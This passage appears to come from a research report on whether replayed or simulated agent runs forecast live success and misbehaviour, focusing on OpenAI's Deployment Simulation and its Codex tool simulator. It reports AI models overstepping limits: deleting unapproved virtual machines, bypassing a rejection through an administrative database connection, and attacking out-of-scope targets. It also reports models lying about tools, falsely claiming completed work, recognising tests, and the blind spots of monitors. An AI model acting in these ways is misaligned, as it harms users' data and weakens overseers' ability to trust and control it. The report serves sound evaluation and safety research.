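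Lu and colleagues report that SOP explains 93% of the variation in live success (R² = 0.934), compared with 47% for step accuracy. A straight line fitted to the nine models in the table explains 71% with SOP and 50% with step accuracy. Five of the nine are versions of one model, and SOP resembles the procedure used to train two of them. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* tests a similar score that returns to the recorded history after a mismatch instead of stopping. Across six models, a small sample, this score correlated more strongly with live success than ordinary step accuracy did. The paper describes the score as a better guide to single decisions than to whole runs, and warns against using it in place of live tests.

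Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a bound that separates the reasons for such disagreements:

live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

H is the maximum number of steps, M is step accuracy, and η is the share of the agent's actions that are valid but differ from the recorded one. C is the highest ratio, across all states, of how often the agent reaches a state in live use to how often that state occurs in the recordings. If H is 10, M is 0.90, η is 0.08 and C is 1, the agent succeeds in at least 80% of runs. If C is 5 instead, this lower bound falls to zero. Two agents with equal step accuracy can therefore succeed at different rates in live use, because one has more valid actions counted as errors or because one strays further from the recorded states. The bound also requires every state that the agent reaches to occur in the recordings, and a coding agent's first unusual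 command would violate this condition.

Open-loop scores predict live success better when the recorded tasks have more accurate labels. Yang and colleagues corrected a widely used set of recorded phone tasks after finding that roughly 20% of its labels had the wrong action type or screen position. Across the 13 single-model agents for which they report both scores, step accuracy on the corrected set has a correlation of 0.87 with live success in AndroidWorld. *OpenCUA* (2025) accepts several valid actions at each step and also reports a clear correlation with live success when agents have only 15 steps, which leaves little time to recover from errors. Open-loop scores were again better at ranking agents than at predicting their live success rates. In the GUI-Libra results, two agents with step accuracies of 46.5% and 49.0% completed 7.8% and 29.6% of live tasks.

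Some open-loop tests count a task as failed after a single mismatch. This tends to make agents look worse than they are because, as *UItron* (2025) points out, they can explore and recover in live use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% on recordings to 36% on live websites. The error isn't always the same for every model, though. *WebCanvas* (2024) found that some models were competitive on recorded pages but not on live ones.

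Recordings also go out of date: Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from a collection of recorded web sessions and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They built a new live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, on which the best of six agents succeeded in 61% of tasks. Several agents' previously reported success rates on another benchmark, WebVoyager, were around 90%. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the gap isn't evidence against replay. Its tasks were easier, and a simple agent that relied on Google Search could solve 51% of them. Its automatic grader also often disagreed with human judges, so a closed-loop test can still mislead developers if its tasks are unrepresentative or its grading is lenient.

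### Replay in regression tests

Replay is more dependable for the narrower job of checking that a fix for a known incident still works. Chawla and Koul used cut-point replay for their partly live tests. In this method, a recorder saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, and the developer chooses which of these steps run live with new code and which return recorded outputs. In their refund incident, for example, the model's original request for a refund comes from the recording, and the repaired refund tool runs live and should block it.

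Such a test is fast enough to repeat after every code change. The tests for all six incidents take 3.6 milliseconds in total because no model runs. The researchers also made small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests missed only 31 of those that altered a tool's behaviour on the recorded input. Those 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action.

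Chawla and Koul replaced the model with fixed responses throughout, so these results don't show how a new model would behave. A developer could run a candidate model from the cut and see whether it repeats the old model's unsafe request. For that one decision, the recorded history is exactly what the candidate would see if it took over at that point. But this tests only incidents that have already happened and gives no rate for new ones. To follow the candidate beyond its first response, the developer would also need live tools, which would make the test a fork.

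Because continuations vary by chance, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) holds a run fixed up to a chosen step, continues it many times and reports the distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals. It can redraw the decision at that step with the same model, which provides the same-model control, or swap in a different model. Shah warns that redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to change the outcome when a later decision was responsible. So far, Shah has checked the method only on small artificial examples with known answers and demonstrated it with mocked tools, so its accuracy on real coding runs is unknown.

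Recorded runs can also supply the task and starting point for a fully live test. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes how to reconstruct a user's project and installed software from a coding agent's log. The original tool calls are replayed in the reconstruction, and a language model scores how closely each result matches the recorded one. Other agents then repair the files or software that caused low scores and rerun the replay. Once the reconstruction passes, a candidate agent can start from the user's request without inheriting the old model's edits or transcript. The old tool outputs are used only to check the reconstruction, and they can't be used to check parts of the project that the old model never touched.

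## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations

The experiments with forked runs measured how often agents fail at tasks, not how often they misbehave. OpenAI has compared forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour for ChatGPT using Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026 that regenerates single turns. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, every error larger than 2× was an underestimate. The comparison excluded Codex traffic, so it is only indirect evidence about coding agents.

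### How OpenAI makes a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the candidate model write the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT's.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
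4. **Freeze.** Fix a grading prompt for every known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit found. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After the release, apply the same graders to the model's real replies.

The forecasts are rates per turn, because the graders label only the last reply. The same graders produce the measured rates that the forecasts are compared with, so the comparison can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases, a forecast can match the measured rate and still be half the true rate.

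The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool, and signs of evaluation awareness. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought).

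The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Codex, business accounts, OpenAI employees, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The sample is therefore missing much of the work that most resembles a coding agent's.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI already had a test set for comparing models, Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Over all 27 comparisons, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

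Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the forecasts from replayed conversations were right for 9 of 10 large changes, and those from Challenging Prompts were right for 7. Extremism is also so rare that some of its changes may be noise. The fall from 2.0 to 0.8 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was a drop from roughly four cases to two. Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4, and the researchers predicted the other nine after those models had been released.

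A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even if its estimates of that rate are wrong. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the actual harassment rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0 per 100,000, while the simulated rate fell from 34.2 to 29.2. Both simulated rates were about half the actual ones, so the simulation still showed a decrease.

### How far off the rates were

Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories in three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5× and says that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

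| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× too low |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× too low |
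| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× too low |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× too high |
| False claims of completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× too high |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× too low |

The first five rows contain every error above 2×, all of them underestimates. The largest overestimate among the 20 categories was 1.5×. A developer relying on these forecasts would have been surprised mainly by more misbehaviour than expected.

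The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. Based on the published rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the observed rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is about 1.5× in both cases.

### Simulation against the assumption that nothing changes

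Williams and colleagues tested whether simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two thirds of the time.

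Three categories dominate the average. The simulation gained on the other method by correctly predicting that lying about tools would triple, but it lost about as much on fabricated facts. It also lost on calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have been almost equal.

The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, and using the old rates as the forecast can never predict one. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and selecting those categories afterwards guarantees that the old rates are off by at least 1.5×.

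The simulation had mixed results in warning of large increases. Seven categories became at least 1.5 times as common in GPT-5.4, but of these, only lying about tools had a forecast clearly that far above GPT-5.2's actual rate. Comparing two simulations works better in some cases. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, which would have triggered a warning, and the actual rate more than doubled.

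The simulation's forecasts were also closer to the actual rates than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line to the three earlier models' results. This method works badly when a model passes the whole test. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

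### How the registered forecasts changed

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, meaning that they filed their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. They later revised the forecasts and corrected two errors:

| Version | Compared with GPT-5.2's old rates | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
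| Revised forecasts, 20 April | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

OpenAI revised its forecasts in April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding on the release.

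After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a programming error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. Correcting both errors made the simulation look worse. The researchers say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The simulation did not clearly beat the assumption of no change in any version of the analysis.

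GPT-5.4 appears to have come out a day before the forecasts of 6 March, which the researchers describe as prerelease. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to begin seven days after release, started on 12 March. The card contains forecasts from an early version of the method. They imply a harassment rate of 46.6 per 100,000, which is closer to the actual 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5. The changes to the simulation therefore did not improve every forecast, though one category is not enough to show that the early version was better.

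### Old conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because the candidate is continuing another model's conversations, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4:

- **A:** its rate when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, which is the forecast
- **B:** its rate when it continued its own conversations in the simulation, which is available only after release
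- **C:** its actual rate in ChatGPT

A and B differ only in the conversations, so the gap between them measures the effect of old prefixes. B and C both use GPT-5.4's own conversations, so the gap between them measures the effect of the environment. The two gaps can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The worst errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since changed it.

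According to imitation learning theory, a policy can behave very differently in states created by another policy. In chat, this effect was modest for one model and its immediate predecessor, but it may be larger when the models differ more. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover a new model with very different tools or abilities, whose users may make different requests.

The traffic also changes while a model is in use. A typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The researchers conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might have reduced the error from old prefixes.

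### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before users did.

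The simulation was much worse at measuring the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0, but the actual rate tripled to 35.2. Most of this error came from the environment. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, so differences in how the simulation offers that tool, or in what the tool returns, could change how often the behaviour occurs. Simulations of coding agents may be especially prone to this kind of error, because nearly every step a coding agent takes is a tool call.

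The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would probably have found any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming it detects every behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is the detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers need targeted tests or rare-event sampling for those.

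### Checking the environment before a release

A developer can measure the error from the environment before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the actual one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2×, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. This suggests that the environment has improved, but the check covered only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the simulation now handles calculator hacking correctly.

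Adjusting the new model's forecast by the old model's error doesn't reliably make it more accurate. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast by the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original 36.5 was. But the same correction improves the forecast in only four of the nine categories with published figures.

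OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. For instance, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false reports of fabricated facts. Frequent changes to the simulation also make it harder to learn from past forecasts. By the GPT-5.6 release, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates.

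### Whether simulating more turns would help

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, although a real user would react to it. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their finding seems to contradict the driving studies, in which planners that predicted well from recorded positions left the road once their own errors accumulated.

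Part of the explanation is that a rate per turn doesn't accumulate the way a car's position does. The sampled messages also come from every stage of a conversation, so the test includes late turns, although another model wrote the earlier replies. The 2.5× limit on errors from old prefixes suggests that this substitution did little harm. Simulating more turns would also require a simulated user, which would introduce more errors. Finally, the environment was causing errors as large as 21×, so the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit from extra turns.

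A coding agent's turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an early mistake can affect later steps even when only one turn is regenerated, if the tools respond to the agent. The chat result concerns only the user's later messages, so it doesn't justify stopping a coding agent after its first few commands.

It might still hold for coding sessions in which each request is separate, but is less likely to when a user's fifth request builds on the files from the first four. If a test regenerates only the fifth turn, the candidate model starts with its predecessor's files and conversation. In experiments by Ganz and colleagues, inheriting another model's work changed failure rates by a factor of 1.3 to 2. A developer could check how much this matters by starting from the same logged sessions, regenerating one turn in some runs and several in others, and comparing the rates of misbehaviour.

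### Whether the model can recognise the test

Deployment Simulation produces clearly less evaluation awareness than standard tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations and compared the results with its real ChatGPT traffic and with standard tests. They measured evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified whether each conversation or run came from a test. One monitor flagged statements in the model's reasoning that its alignment was being tested, and another flagged metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

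| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | SWE-bench | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 29.1% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The judge also classified three other standard tests, of mathematics, research questions and coding, as tests in 99% to 100% of cases. They were often recognizable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. When the judge misclassified real traffic as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

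The similarity between 5.1% and 5.4% is reassuring, but it is expected because most of the text in the simulated conversations is real. The comparison also used GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, the candidate reads replies written by a different model and might notice that it did not write them. The judge's verdict also doesn't show whether the tested model had the same suspicion or acted on it.

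The slightly lower rate of test awareness in the simulation may come from a flaw. According to a reply under the forum announcement by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, which may explain why awareness is lower in the simulation than in real use. If the simulation contains fewer tool errors, it probably also contains fewer of the situations that provoke misbehaviour, and would therefore underestimate how often misbehaviour occurs.

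The result may not extend to coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation of internal Codex traffic in which 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs showed evaluation awareness in their reasoning, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. People who contributed to WildChat got free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

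Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't read it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. Even on these old conversations, GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use. A test can therefore reveal a new model's habits even if they don't appear in the recorded conversations.

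Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for the six categories they consider closest to agents' work as for the other categories. These six include lying about tools and false claims of completed work. The factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all misaligned behaviour, so it must come from a different calculation. But the forecasts could plausibly be weaker in these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved tools or work in several steps. The actual rates used for comparison also came from ChatGPT, so even these six categories were tested mostly on chat.

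## OpenAI's simulated tools for internal coding traffic

OpenAI excluded Codex from its ChatGPT forecasts. In a separate experiment, it replayed its employees' Codex sessions with a language model supplying the tool outputs. A language-model judge could hardly distinguish the resulting runs from real ones. There is much less evidence that misbehaviour is as common in the simulated runs as in real ones.

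### From ToolEmu to real coding sessions

Researchers have used language models to simulate tools since ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). GPT-4 read a tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote what the tool might have returned. Another language model graded the finished run for risky behaviour. This let the researchers test agents with dangerous tools without building the tools. Their benchmark had 36 tools and 144 test cases, and even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, according to the grader. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid in the real world, so the rest were artefacts of the simulation or the grading.

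ToolEmu was built to find failures in deliberately risky situations, while Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often failures occur in ordinary work. Forecasting requires a more accurate simulator, because a false failure distorts the forecast instead of only wasting a reviewer's time.

According to OpenAI, a real coding session is hard to replay because it may depend on network services, other machines and files that nobody can restore to their earlier state. Connecting the candidate to the live systems would solve that problem but risk the harms that the test is meant to forecast.

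OpenAI chose internal traffic partly because it deploys new models internally before releasing them to the public, so internal use needs its own risk assessment. It also regarded coding as a stress test for the whole method.

### Four aids for the simulator

The experiment used about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, then the candidate for deployment, regenerated the last turn of each run. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the output with the help of four aids.

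The simulator could read the original run. If GPT-5.5 issued a command that GPT-5.4 had also issued, the simulator could return the recorded output, and if the command was only similar, it could adapt a recorded output. The recording also preserved chance events, such as a service being briefly unreachable. Williams and colleagues note that the recording helps less when the candidate takes a very different path, as the weaker models in Gonuguntla's forked runs usually did.

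The simulator also had the codebase in a container, at the version the employee had been working on and with any files not yet under version control. If a command didn't need the network or any other outside state, the simulator could run it and return the actual result. The design therefore combines simulation with sandboxed execution. In the `page_count` example, the simulator could run the project's tests on the candidate's own edit and return the real results, which a full replay gets wrong. Williams and colleagues don't give the share of outputs that came from execution, so their results can't show how well a language model would simulate the tools without a container.

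For calls that reached beyond the codebase, the simulator could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. It could look up, for instance, what an internal deployment tool normally prints when it succeeds.

Finally, the simulator had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned. This probably leaves two problems. A service may have changed since the original session, and the candidate's actions cannot change the service. Suppose the candidate closes a ticket in the company's issue tracker and then lists the open tickets. The ticket is still open in the real tracker, so the simulator has to track the change and correct the list. If it doesn't, the candidate's action has no effect on what it sees next, and the simulation is open-loop at that point.

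All the aids that the researchers tested separately appeared to make the runs more realistic, and combining them helped further.

### What the judge could tell

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared history and two versions of the final turn, in random order, and asked it to pick the real turn from the log over the simulated one. The judge picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

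The rise from 11.6% to 49.5% is good evidence that the aids matter. The final figure is harder to interpret because the researchers developed the simulator and the judge together. Over eight rounds, agents alternated between rewriting the simulator's prompt to fool the judge and rewriting the judge's prompt to detect the simulator. Strengthening the judge made the test harder, but the agents also tuned the simulator to this one judge. A different judge, or an engineer who knows the company's tools, might notice other errors.

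GPT-5.4 also wrote the real turn and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, so a careful judge might tell them apart even if both had used real tools. A result of 49.5% could therefore mean that the judge overlooked differences, or that its errors cancelled out. If it always recognised the simulated turn in a fifth of the pairs, say those with many network requests, but mistook GPT-5.5's cleaner work for the real turn in 62% of the others, the overall result would still be about 50%.

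Even a perfect judge would reveal little about rare behaviour. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 1% of real turns and the simulator's mistakes prevent it entirely. A perfect judge could identify the real turn in that 1% of pairs but would have to guess in the rest, so it would be right 50.5% of the time, the accuracy that Williams and colleagues measured. The simulation would be almost indistinguishable from real use but would still forecast a rate of zero. OpenAI's most serious categories are about a hundred times rarer than this.

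A single tool output can decide whether an agent misbehaves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a real session in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of that model, to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. If a simulator had returned a plausible list containing the three names for the first lookup, the run would have looked realistic and ended without incident.

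The opposite error is also possible. In one simulated session in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the user asked for some fake accounts in a test workspace. The normal route rejected the request, and the model used an administrative connection to write the accounts directly into the database. The card doesn't say where the rejection came from, but if the original service would have accepted the request, the simulator provoked a violation that would not have occurred in real use.

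### Which sessions the sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code. They sampled those sessions uniformly, but they may differ from the sessions that were excluded. Work spread over several remote machines is probably harder to restore than an edit in one repository. It also offers more opportunities to delete other people's data or use their credentials. If so, the sample underestimates the most serious misbehaviour, however accurate the simulator is.

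Employee coding sessions also can't represent everything a model does inside a company. OpenAI cites an incident involving the company Hugging Face as an example of severe misbehaviour by earlier models, and says the incident centred on difficult cybersecurity exercises. When OpenAI later built a test from the hardest of those exercises and planted forbidden shortcuts in it, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, without the usual safeguards. In simulated Codex traffic, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by the same model in 0.135% of tasks. The simulated-traffic figure shows roughly how the model behaves on employees' usual requests, but not how it behaves when a task is nearly impossible and a shortcut is available.

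### The same model in simulation and in real use

OpenAI also tested the simulator more directly by having GPT-5.4 continue its own recorded sessions. OpenAI reports that the simulated and actual rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the judge's verdict because the rate of misbehaviour is what a developer wants to forecast.

How much this check proves depends on the width of the error bars. At a rate of 0.01%, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 cases, and a count of 12 is compatible with an expected number from 6 to 21. A simulator that halved the rate of such rare behaviour could easily pass. The check is stricter for common, minor misbehaviour because the error bars are narrower.

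The same-model test is also easier for the simulator than a real forecast. GPT-5.4 is more likely than a new model to repeat commands from its own log, and the simulator can copy the recorded outputs of those commands. The simulator has to invent outputs for commands that aren't in the log. The test therefore shows how accurate the simulator is under favourable conditions. It can't measure the error for GPT-5.5, which could be larger.

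### The forecast for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's monitor is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

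In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 calls the difference slight and says nearly all of it was low severity. The level 3 rate was 0.01% per turn for both models, and neither reached level 4.

OpenAI then grouped the flagged runs by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. The patterns that had become more common included treating existing work as the model's own, ignoring the user's limits on which code to change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. A developer can use such a list to decide what to fix even if the exact rates are wrong.

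The forecast also depends on which misbehaviour the monitor can detect. OpenAI tested the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as level 3, and it gave the right level or higher in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69%. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed a category from the monitor's instructions and tested it on examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but fewer than half as level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss a serious new behaviour that appeared in the simulation. OpenAI was developing extra stages to send reviewers unusual cases rated at lower levels.

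### Later forecasts and a check against real use

OpenAI repeated the simulation for two later models. In each case, it had the candidate and its predecessor continue the same sessions:

| Candidate | Judge | Simulated turn picked as real | Serious misbehaviour (level 3 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, research paper | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5, system card | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.01%, the same as GPT-5.4 |
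| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | More often than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 0.063%, against 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The judge distinguished simulated turns from real ones more often in the last two rows. The newer judge may be better at the task, or the candidates may write less like the models in the logs. Either way, the near-perfect score in the research paper did not hold for later models.

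The card for GPT-5.6 compares the simulation's forecast with real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's work inside the company. The card gives no figures for either increase, but the simulation correctly predicted a change for the worse, which is the kind of prediction a developer most needs.

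This check covers only the change in rate from one model to the next, so the rate itself could still be far off, as it was for harassment in ChatGPT. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using, so the simulation did not rely only on the previous model's traffic. Employees may give a new model different work, which could affect the monitored rates. OpenAI cites such shifts as a reason for comparing models on identical sessions.

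The same card gives a figure for the simulator's error on misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.5×, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. A similar figure for Codex would be more useful to a developer than another result from the judge.

The forecast for GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed. OpenAI used 54,218 tasks with at least one tool call and a recoverable workspace, and ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness that employees use. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 30% and 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement within the simulation. Minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for credentials more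 often. The card's account of the simulation does not compare these rates with those in Astra's actual use.

Developers can't link these forecasts into a longer trend. The level 3 rate was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in one card and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol in another, but between the two, OpenAI adjusted its severity levels, expanded its list of categories from 6 to 11, and replayed different tasks. Some of the apparent fourteenfold rise must come from the model, since the GPT-5.6 simulation also found an increase, but the published figures don't show how much.

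### When the model doubts its tools

GPT-6 Astra had a 9.6% rate of evaluation awareness in the simulated Codex sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. To check whether this explained Astra's lower rate of misbehaviour, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model said it suspected a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This makes it less likely that suspicion explains the improvement, but it doesn't rule out suspicions the models didn't state.

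OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative than the much lower awareness rate in the original sessions, because those sessions came from several models. But the judge's result measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can tell a simulated turn from a real one when shown both, not what Astra itself suspects. Reasoning about grading or oversight in general, though, was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so the problem may grow with newer models.

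The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty in a test where language models simulated every tool call. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Some of these simulated attacks involved false identities and malicious contributions to open-source projects.

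Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly concludes that nobody can be harmed, the test overestimates the danger. But the institute can't yet say how much such thoughts affect Astra's behavior. In earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly declared parts of their environment to be simulated before going beyond their instructions.

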